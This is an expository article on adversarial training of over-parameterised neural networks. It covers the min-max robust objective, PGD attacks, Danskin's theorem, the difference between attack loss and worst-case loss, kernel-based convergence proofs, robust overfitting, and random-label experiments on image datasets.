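# Why adversarial training can fit its training data robustly in over-parameterised neural networks

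## What does it mean for adversarial training to reach a low robust training loss?

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the network's answer. In each round, an attack algorithm alters the training inputs to make the current network do as badly as possible, and a gradient step then improves the network on the altered inputs. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe it as the de facto approach to robustness. When the network is large relative to its training set, the trained network often answers correctly on the training examples even when the attack alters them. Optimisation theory has only partly explained this outcome.

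An adversarial example is an input that a model classified correctly until someone changed it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and made the model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in a chosen direction, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They explained that when a model sums over hundreds of pixels, a small shift in each can add up to a large change in the model's output.

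Fitting the training data robustly does not solve the practical problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day". But any explanation has to begin with the training fit, which is itself puzzling.

### The objective and the training loop

Write $f_W(x)$ for the output of a network with weights W on input x. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss reachable nearby:

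$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le \rho} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

The perturbation radius ρ limits how far x′ may lie from the original input. Most experiments measure this distance in the max norm (ℓ∞), which caps the change in each coordinate separately, while many proofs use Euclidean distance (ℓ2). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this min-max objective the standard way to think about the subject, though they trace similar formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation corresponds to attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation to training one.

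Nobody solves either problem exactly. What people run is a loop, which Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, write down roughly as follows:

1. Draw the starting weights at random.
2. Run the attack on every training example against the current network. For each $x_i$ it returns a point $\tilde{x}_i$ within ρ of $x_i$. The label $y_i$ stays the same.
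3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the pairs $(\tilde{x}_i, y_i)$ with respect to the weights, treating the $\tilde{x}_i$ as constants, and take one step against it.
4. Discard the perturbed inputs and return to step 2 with the new weights.

In practice each round uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole set.

Step 3 treats the $\tilde{x}_i$ as constants, even though they depend on the weights the attack used to find them. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one point in the ball attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that point, with the point held fixed.

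The theorem guarantees less when several points tie. Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that the gradient at any one of the tied points still yields a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. For example, two tied points might have loss gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) with respect to the weights. A step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss at the first point but raises it at the second, so the maximum rises, however short the step. Real attacks also return only approximate maxima, and real networks are not differentiable everywhere. Step 3 is therefore a well-motivated heuristic, and a proof of convergence cannot simply assume that it lowers the worst-case loss.

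For step 2 the usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name has stuck although the attack climbs the loss). It starts from a random point in the ball around $x_i$ and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(f_W(x^{k}), y_i)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the attack's step size and Π moves a point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, Π just clips each coordinate to within ρ of its original value. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack can get from the centre of the ball to its edge. A single step of length ρ from $x_i$ itself, without the random start, is the older "fast gradient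 sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues.

### Two losses that are easy to confuse

The min-max objective contains a true maximum, whereas the training loop only ever sees what its attack finds. That leaves two different quantities. The worst-case robust loss is

$$L_*(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\rho} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(x'), y_i\big)$$

and the attack loss, for an attack A that returns the point $A(x_i)$, is

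$$L_A(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(A(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

The attack loss never exceeds the worst-case loss. The point $A(x_i)$ lies in the ball, so the loss there is at most the maximum over the ball. Since this is true for every example, it is also true for the average. The two losses are equal only if the attack finds a worst point for every example.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) call $L_A$ the surrogate loss in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Their definition allows any rule for picking a point in the ball, including one that leaves the input unchanged, in which case $L_A$ is the ordinary training loss. So "the robust training loss went to zero" means very little unless the reader knows which loss it was and, if it was an attack loss, which attack was used.

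A low worst-case loss $L_*$ limits the share of training examples that any perturbation within the radius can cause the network to misclassify. For example, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is the network's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. A wrong answer has z ≤ 0, so its loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If $L_*$ is 0.01, then at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of the training examples can have a harmful perturbation within the radius. Once $L_*$ falls below (ln 2)/n, none can, and the network fits the whole training set robustly. Mądry and colleagues stress this as the attraction of the min-max objective, since a small value is a guarantee against every permitted attack. The same arithmetic applied to $L_A$ bounds only the share of examples on which the attack A succeeds.

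### The linear case, where the attack is exact

For a linear classifier with output ⟨w, x⟩, the worst perturbation has a formula. If w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = 1, the margin is 3 + 4 = 7 and the logistic loss is about 0.0009. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of radius 0.5 moves x directly against w, which has length 5. It shifts x by −0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.6). This reduces the margin to 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5, which equals 7 − 0.5 · 5, and raises the loss to about 0.011.

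A weaker attack that used the whole budget on the first coordinate would reach (0.5, 1), with a margin of 5.5 and an attack loss of about 0.004. This is below the worst-case loss of 0.011, which no attack within the budget can exceed.

The general argument takes one line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length at most ρ changes ⟨w, x⟩ by at most ρ‖w‖, and the move against w achieves this. So the worst-case loss on an example is

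$$\mathrm{loss}\big(y\langle w,x\rangle - \rho\|w\|\big)$$

where loss is now a decreasing function of the margin. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove this for any such loss. Under the max norm the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, takes the place of ‖w‖. In the example the margin would drop to 7 − 0.5 · 7 = 3.5.

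For a linear model, the worst-case logistic loss is convex in the weights w. If some hyperplane separates the two classes by a linear margin τ larger than ρ, then some choice of weights makes the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Charles and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the exact adversarial examples then reduces the worst-case loss at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, up to logarithmic factors. Feng and Paudice also prove a rate of about 1/t on a fixed dataset, for any constant step size under the max norm. But they show that for any number of steps fixed in advance, there is a separable dataset on which the loss is still above a positive constant that depends only on the radius.

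No such formula is available for general networks. The standard hidden unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for a large class of ReLU networks, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a closely related problem, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output, is NP-hard even with a single layer and a single output. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no efficient algorithm can even approximate the smallest harmful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP. *Security Properties of Neural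 Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies certification, which means proving that the outputs stay within bounds for every permitted input, as co-NP-complete.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the hardness is not confined to the contrived weights used in these proofs. Under a standard complexity assumption, exact verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer even after Gaussian noise perturbs every weight. These results still concern worst-case networks, and the networks that training produces may be much easier to verify. But the results rule out a general, efficient replacement for the linear formula, so a proof about adversarial training has to allow for an attack that may not find the worst perturbation.

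### Wide networks and random starts

Most of the proofs concern a network with one layer of hidden units, usually called a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights:

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma\big(\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

Here m is the width, the number of hidden units. Unit r computes a sum of the d input coordinates weighted by $w_r$, adds an offset $b_r$ and applies the ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the results weighted by $a_r$. Training in these proofs typically changes only the hidden weights $w_r$, which contain md adjustable numbers, and leaves the $a_r$ and $b_r$ at their starting values. A network is over-parameterised when md is far larger than n, and the theorems usually require a width that grows as some power of n, often a large power.

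At random initialisation, the $w_r$ are independent Gaussian draws and the output weights have random signs. The scale varies from paper to paper. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) uses the common convention in which each entry of $w_r$ has variance 1, there are no offsets, and every $a_r$ is ±1/√m. On an input of unit length, each unit contributes about 1/√m with a random sign, so the m contributions largely cancel and the output is of order 1 at any width. Zhang and colleagues give the hidden weights and offsets variance 1/m and set the output weights to ±1/m^(1/3), which makes the starting output shrink as the width grows. In their two-layer analysis, Gao and colleagues pair each hidden unit with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so the network's output starts at exactly zero.

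The theorems depend on these choices. Their conclusions hold with high probability over the random draw, and the scale determines how far each unit must move to change the output by a useful amount. In a very wide network, many tiny movements can add up to a large change in the output.

### Three parts of the question

Let W be the weights that training returns and let W° be any other weights one cares to compare them with. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives an identity:

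$$L_*(W) \;=\; L_*(W^\circ) \;+\; \big[L_A(W) - L_*(W^\circ)\big] \;+\; \big[L_*(W) - L_A(W)\big]$$

To explain why adversarial training fits its training data robustly, we have to show that, for some W°, each term on the right is small.

The first term can be small only if a robustly fitting network exists. None exists if two inputs with opposite labels lie closer together than 2ρ, because the point halfway between them belongs to both perturbation balls, and any output there is wrong for one of the two. The average worst-case logistic loss on those two examples cannot fall below ln 2. If the balls of differently labelled examples are separated, a wide enough network can represent a suitable function, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014, citing the universal approximation theorem. They added that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

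The second term concerns that discovery. It compares the attack loss that gradient descent reaches with the worst-case loss of the comparison network. This part is hard to prove because the loss is not convex in the weights and the perturbed inputs change whenever the weights do. Zhang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, prove it separately from existence and then combine the two results.

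The last term is the gap between the loss the training attack finds and the true worst-case loss. If this gap is large, a low training loss does not show that the classifier is robust. For example, with the earlier linear classifier and the radius raised to 1.5, an attack that leaves every input unchanged gives a loss of 0.0009. The true worst-case margin is 7 − 7.5 = −0.5, so the worst-case perturbation causes a wrong answer, with a loss of about 0.97.

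## What do experiments show about robust training loss?

On small image datasets, a large enough network trained against PGD usually reaches a robust training loss close to zero. These experiments all measure the loss or error rate under an attack, not the exact worst-case loss. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, and their "robust error" is the share it misclassifies.

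### Width and the falling training loss

In early experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the radii and PGD settings given in the previous section, and tracked the loss on the perturbed training images. On both datasets the loss fell steadily over tens of thousands of updates. On CIFAR-10 it also dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent on the weights. They concluded that gradients taken at approximate attack points work in practice, even though the conditions of Danskin's theorem do not hold.

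They then tested the effect of network size on CIFAR-10 by comparing a ResNet, a standard deep network for images, with a version whose layers were up to ten times wider. When they trained on unperturbed images, both networks reached a loss of about 0.004, so even the narrow one had ample capacity to fit them. When they trained against PGD, the narrow network finished with an attack loss of 1.11 and the wide one with 0.022.

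These are cross-entropy losses, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, so the narrow network had learned something but was far from fitting its data. As with the logistic loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so the wide network's average loss of 0.022 means that the training attack succeeded on at most about 3% of the training images.

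Despite this fifty-fold difference in training loss, the two networks had similar robust accuracy on the test set, 43.7% for the narrow network and 45.8% for the wide one. The attack used in training also matters. Training the wide network against the single-step fast gradient sign method gave an even lower attack loss, 0.006, but the resulting network had 0% test accuracy against PGD.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a convolutional network with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. The attack loss at the end of training fell as the networks grew. The small networks failed completely against PGD and predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. Mądry and colleagues argued that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points and still cut through the perturbation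 balls around them, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than a small network can represent.

The experiment alone cannot confirm that explanation. The final loss could be high because no network of that size can fit the training data robustly, or because such a network exists but training does not find it.

### Robust overfitting

A network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. The attack was PGD with 10 steps of 2/255, within a max-norm radius of 8/255.

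The robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first of these cuts, then rose and ended at 51.4%, while the robust training loss continued to fall substantially. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set with a Wide ResNet of the same width, the same radius and a 10-step PGD attack. They used no explicit regularisation in that run, whereas Rice and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

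Rice and colleagues found the same rise in test error on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for max-norm attacks. The final error is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
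| ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the network with the lowest robust test error) to 13.4% at the end of training, so the damage was specific to robustness. A weak training attack does not explain the result either. Rice and colleagues used the same attack on training and test images, and a network that had only learned to defeat a weak attack would make more errors on the training images under a stronger one.

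Widening a network and training it for longer both give it more opportunity to fit the data. Wider networks generally had lower robust test error, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training, but at every width, training past the best checkpoint increased that error. Over-parameterisation therefore helps the network fit its training data but is not the direct cause of robust overfitting.

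Dong and colleagues proposed that robust overfitting comes from how training treats difficult examples. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, but the usual loss penalises anything less than full confidence in one label throughout the perturbation ball. On this view, the network learns the easier images first and later memorises the difficult ones, which reduces its robustness elsewhere. They found no robust overfitting at small perturbation radii. They also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by attack loss. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the images rather than the randomness of one training run.

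One test of this idea penalised the network for moving away from a running average of its earlier predictions, which discourages sudden confidence on difficult images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the final robust test accuracy from 44.9% to 54.8%. The improvement fits the explanation, although the penalty may also help for other reasons. Other researchers explain robust overfitting with kernel methods.

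Whatever the cause, the practical remedy has been to stop training early. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation (altering training images to add variety), but none of these alone improved much on early stopping. When they held back 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point, a ResNet-18 reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

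This complicates the claim that robust models fit their training data. A practitioner would keep a checkpoint from earlier in training, when the robust training loss is still well above its final value. The networks that fit their training data almost perfectly have kept training after their robustness on new data started to decline.

When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, they no longer saw severe robust overfitting. The best checkpoint had a robust test error of 40.2%, but the test error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch even after the robust training error had levelled off.

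The evidence for a nearly complete robust fit comes from experiments from 2017 to 2021 on image datasets about the size of CIFAR-10. These experiments do not show that the most robust vision models of 2026 fit their training data robustly, especially when training uses millions of synthetic images. A larger dataset gives the network more perturbation balls to fit, so the CIFAR-10 results may not carry over. The experiments also do not cover language models trained against continuous attacks, which perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model.

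The ImageNet result supports the same caution. Rice and colleagues continued training published ResNet-50 models, and the max-norm model appeared not to have converged at its original final learning rate. Its robust test error was 66.4% at the start of this further training and 62.7% at its best, even though the radius was only half that used for CIFAR-10. The error later rose to 85.5%, which shows that robust overfitting can occur at this scale, but test error doesn't measure how close the training loss came to zero.

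### Large radii and small networks

When perturbation balls with different labels overlap, no network can fit the data robustly. Mądry and colleagues give an extreme case in which an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same uniform grey. But adversarial training can have difficulty fitting the data robustly even when the perturbations are much too small for the balls to overlap.

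Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the radius changes the optimisation problem. They illustrate it with a model that has a single weight θ and a single training input x = 1, with the loss

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta x}\big)$$

Without an attack, gradient descent moves θ towards large negative values and the loss goes to zero. An attacker who can move x by up to ρ sets x to 1 + ρ when θ is positive and 1 − ρ when θ is negative. Near θ = 0, the slope of the loss is half the input the attacker chose.

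With ρ = 0.6, the slope of the loss is about 0.8 just to the right of zero and 0.2 just to the left. Gradient descent moves θ downwards on both sides, so θ crosses zero and training can reach a low loss. With ρ = 1.2, the slopes are 1.1 and −0.1, so gradient descent pushes θ back towards zero from either side. The lowest possible loss is then ln 2, at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

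Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Beyond some radius, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss and gives a constant classifier. The proof uses convexity, so it does not apply to deep networks. But deep networks usually start with small weights, and Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether training had similar difficulty moving away from them.

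In one study, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation radii with a 10-step PGD attack and tracked the first 2,000 updates. At larger radii, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and the robust training error fell more slowly. In some experiments, training never recovered and ended with a constant classifier.

Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training, as expected near a minimum. In adversarial training it stayed well above zero, so the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped. The gradient was larger for larger perturbation radii.

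The one-weight example also shows why this can happen. At θ = 0 the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when ρ = 0.6, because the worst input changes abruptly from 0.4 to 1.6. For more general models, Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss changes at a rate of at most A as the weights change, and at most B as the input changes. They then prove that

$$\|\nabla L_*(W_1)-\nabla L_*(W_2)\| \;\le\; A\,\|W_1-W_2\| + 2\rho B$$

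The last term does not shrink as the two sets of weights get closer, so the worst-case gradient may jump after an arbitrarily small step. The largest jump the bound allows grows with the radius. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that a given network has large jumps.

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for the jumps in trained networks. They moved the weights slightly forwards and backwards along a chosen direction and compared the perturbations that the attack found for the two resulting networks. The perturbations were nearly the same when the direction was random, but much less alike when it was the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. This supports their explanation, at least near the end of training.

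Narrow ReLU networks can also fail when every unit in one layer outputs zero on every training image. The later layers then receive no information about the input, and no gradient reaches the earlier ones, so the network gives a constant output and cannot recover by gradient descent. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the width is small and the radius is large. Adversarial training tends to favour inactive units because perturbations cannot change a constant output.

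This suggests another explanation for the failures that Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks. Liu and colleagues argue that a small network often has weights that would make it robust, but that adversarial training at a fixed radius fails to find them. They cite work in which researchers trained a large robust network and then removed parts of it, leaving a small network that was still robust. If they are right, extra width helps the network represent a robust fit and also helps gradient descent find one.

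Liu and colleagues provide more evidence by changing the training schedule. They started with a perturbation radius of zero and raised it gradually to its target. On MNIST with a target radius of 0.4, this lowered the robust test error of a small convolutional network from 8.6% to about 6.7% under the PGD attack used in training. It also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a linear increase in the radius lowered the error less, from 55.0% to 53.5%. These are test errors, so they measure the training fit only indirectly. But the gradual schedule uses the same architecture and ends with the same objective as the fixed one, so the benefit must come from the path the optimisation takes.

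### Random labels

Dong and colleagues made the fitting problem harder by replacing each CIFAR-10 label with one drawn uniformly at random from the ten classes, so two similar images of ships might be labelled "frog" and "truck". No general rule connects these labels to the images, so the network can fit them only by memorising each image. Large networks do this easily in ordinary training.

They kept the Wide ResNet, the radius and the PGD attack from their run on the true labels, and compared standard PGD training with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that minimises

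$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\rho}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(x_i)\,\|\,p_W(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_W(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the right label on the original image. The second penalises any change in the prediction on nearby images, whether or not the original prediction was right. The experiments use β = 6.

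With the true labels, both standard PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without the attack. With random labels, TRADES again reached nearly 100%, while standard PGD training failed to converge. Dong and colleagues found the same difference with other datasets, architectures and perturbation norms. They also varied the number of attack steps, the optimiser and the radius one at a time, but standard PGD training did not converge under any setting they tried.

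The success of TRADES shows that this architecture can fit random labels against a 10-step PGD attack, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why standard PGD training fails. This is weaker evidence that the network can fit the labels throughout each perturbation ball, since a stronger attack might find errors that PGD missed.

Dong and colleagues traced the difference to the early part of training. In the first 25 epochs of TRADES on random labels, accuracy on the original images started to rise while robust accuracy did not. The first term of the loss had a much larger gradient than the second, so the network memorised the original images first and fitted the perturbed images around them later. Standard PGD training has no such phase because every update uses perturbed images, which change as the weights do.

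Another group proved nearly the same bound on gradient jumps as Liu and colleagues and measured the jumps directly. When they moved the starting weights slightly in a random direction, the gradient of the PGD loss changed abruptly, while the gradients of the ordinary and TRADES losses changed more smoothly. During PGD training, the gradients for the same images pointed in less similar directions from one epoch to the next. These measurements show that instability accompanied the failure, but they do not by themselves show that it caused the failure.

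An intervention makes the causal claim more convincing. Dong and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the PGD attack loss, and gradually moved all the weight from the first to the second:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\rho}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_W(x'),y_i\big)$$

Training on random labels converged when λ rose from 0 to 1, even though the final objective was the same one on which standard PGD training had failed. A low attack loss was therefore reachable under that objective, and whether gradient descent reached it depended on the early part of training.

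They also mixed true and random labels in different proportions. As the share of random labels grew, the gap between training and test accuracy widened steadily, until PGD training stopped converging. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) made little difference to whether TRADES could memorise the data.

The convergence theorems for wide networks in the near-initialisation regime, in which each weight moves very little, require the training inputs to be far enough apart but allow arbitrary labels. They therefore guarantee convergence on random labels as well as true ones if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough. The failed runs do not contradict these theorems, because practical networks are far narrower than the theorems require and are trained with much larger steps. But in these experiments the labels decided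 whether standard PGD training converged, and a guarantee that holds for any labels cannot explain that difference. Dong and colleagues likewise concluded that the existing convergence analyses, including those of Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, could hardly explain their findings.

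## Why do the proofs for ordinary training not carry over?

Ordinary training is also a nonconvex problem, but proofs published in 2018 by Du and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song show that gradient descent from random weights drives the ordinary training loss to zero in very wide networks. These proofs rely on the training inputs staying fixed, whereas in adversarial training the attack changes them after every step.

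### The kernel argument for ordinary training

Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss, and write r for the list of the n errors, so that $r_i = f_W(x_i) - y_i$. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i r_i\nabla_W f_W(x_i)$. To first order, the output at $x_j$ changes by the inner product of this step with $\nabla_W f_W(x_j)$. Doing this for every training input at once gives

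$$r(t+1)\;\approx\;(I-\eta K)\,r(t),\qquad K_{ij}=\langle\nabla_W f_W(x_i),\,\nabla_W f_W(x_j)\rangle$$

The n-by-n matrix K contains the values of the neural tangent kernel on the training inputs. Each entry measures how much a step that corrects the output at one input changes the output at another.

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ is positive and η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the length of r by at most 1 − ηλ, so the errors shrink geometrically. For example, suppose there are two inputs and

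$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. With η = 0.5, errors of (1, 1) shrink to a quarter of their size at each step, because correcting one output also reduces the error in the other. Errors of (1, −1) shrink only to three quarters, because the two corrections partly cancel, but after 20 steps each error is still only about 0.003 in size.

The eigenvalue λ is positive exactly when the n gradients are linearly independent. They usually are at a random start if the network has far more weights than examples, provided the inputs are different enough. Gao and colleagues describe this as the key idea of the earlier proofs: the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of these gradients, is bounded away from zero, so a global minimum lies near every random start.

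K depends on the weights, so the proof also has to show that it barely changes during training. Since the errors shrink geometrically, the steps shrink too, and the total distance the weights travel has a limit that does not grow with the width (under the common scaling with output weights of ±1/√m). A typical one of the m hidden units therefore moves by about 1/√m. A wide enough network stays in this near-initialisation regime, where K remains close to its starting value, λ stays positive, and the errors keep shrinking.

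The same matrix explains why nonconvexity is not a problem here. The squared length of the loss gradient is $r^\top K r$, which is at least λ‖r‖², or 2λ times the loss. This bound, called gradient domination, means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is small, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) with high loss.

### What the attack changes

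In adversarial training, $r_i(t)$ is the error at the perturbed input $\tilde{x}_i(t)$. After the weights change, the attack chooses a new input, and the recursion gains an extra term:

$$r_i(t+1)\;\approx\;\big[(I-\eta K_t)\,r(t)\big]_i+f_{W(t+1)}\big(\tilde{x}_i(t+1)\big)-f_{W(t+1)}\big(\tilde{x}_i(t)\big)$$

Here $K_t$ is the kernel matrix at the inputs that the attack chose in round t. The step reduces the errors at those inputs. But the extra term is the change in output when the attack moves from the old input to the new one, and halving the learning rate η halves the progress of a step but may leave this change as large as before.

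An attack loss can jump when the weights change only slightly. Suppose the loss around one training input is 0.1 at the centre of the ball, with a peak of 1.0 to the left and another of 0.2 to the right. An attack that climbs from the centre goes in whichever direction the loss increases there. If the loss rises very slightly to the right, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the slope and send the attack left. The attack loss then jumps from 0.2 to 1.0, although the worst-case loss stays at about 1.0.

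Robust fitting requires the correct output at every point in every perturbation ball, but the argument for ordinary training fails if all these points are treated as training inputs. There are infinitely many of them, and the kernel matrix for even a fine grid is nearly singular. If two inputs have diagonal entries 1 and an off-diagonal entry k, the smallest eigenvalue of their two-by-two matrix is 1 − k, which approaches zero as the inputs move together and k approaches 1. Adding more inputs to the matrix cannot raise its smallest eigenvalue, so the guaranteed rate of convergence approaches zero as the grid gets finer.

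This is probably too pessimistic. In the slow direction, two neighbouring points have opposite errors, but robust fitting requires the same label at both, so training may never need to make much progress in that direction. The ordinary proof does not use this fact, because it relies on the smallest eigenvalue to handle arbitrary labels.

Gao and colleagues describe obstacles for both losses. For the worst-case loss, nobody can evaluate the maximum, and the Jacobian need not have full rank. For the attack loss, the attack may not even be a continuous function of the weights. The attack loss is therefore neither smooth nor "semi-smooth", a weaker condition that helps with ReLU networks, so the proof no longer has gradient domination or the geometric decrease in the errors. However, if the perturbed inputs stay fixed while the weights move, a wide network is still almost linear in its weights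 near their initial values. Gao and colleagues overcome the obstacles by combining this near-linearity with methods from online learning.

### Danskin's theorem with several worst points

Even with an exact attack, it is unclear whether a training step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives the precise condition. Write φ(W) for the worst-case loss on one example and X*(W) for the set of inputs in the ball that attain it. If the weights move in a direction v of unit length, φ changes at the rate

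$$D_v\,\varphi(W)=\max_{x'\in X^*(W)}\big\langle v,\;\nabla_W\,\mathrm{loss}(f_W(x'),y)\big\rangle$$

The theorem requires the loss to be continuous, and its gradient with respect to the weights to exist everywhere and vary continuously with both the weights and the input. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that ReLU units and max-pooling violate these assumptions.

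When several points tie, a direction lowers the worst-case loss only if it has a negative inner product with the gradient at each point. With the two tied gradients from the first section, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), a step along (−1, −2) works because both inner products are −1. But an attack that returns only one of the tied points does not identify this direction.

Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a smaller example. The attacker picks a number v between −1 and 1, and the loss is Wv, so the worst-case loss is |W|. At W = 0 every v gives the same loss. If the attack returns v = 1, the next gradient step moves W to −η, which raises the worst-case loss. This failure is fairly harmless, since W = 0 is already the minimum. The two-gradient example is more troubling because the loss there could still have fallen.

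Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at perturbations that are well apart but have similarly high losses. This does not prove that exact ties occur in real networks, but near-ties are enough to cause problems when the steps have a fixed length. Suppose the loss at the first point in the example is 0.01 higher than at the second, so that the first is the only worst point and its gradient is the true gradient of φ. A step of length s against that gradient lowers the loss at the first point by s and raises it at the second by s. Any step longer than 0.01 therefore raises the worst-case loss.

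Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, they found that it increased robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using the statistics of the current batch). But PGD still performed better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which are the kind people normally use. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

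A separate problem arises when the attack fails to maximise the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth networks that needs at least one true maximiser to produce a valid generalised gradient. The paper's appendix describes a case where a point that isn't a maximiser gives a zero direction, so gradient descent stops. This could happen in a ReLU network if the attack ended at a point where every hidden unit is inactive. The hidden weights would get no gradient from that point, even if another point in the ball had a higher loss and a useful gradient.

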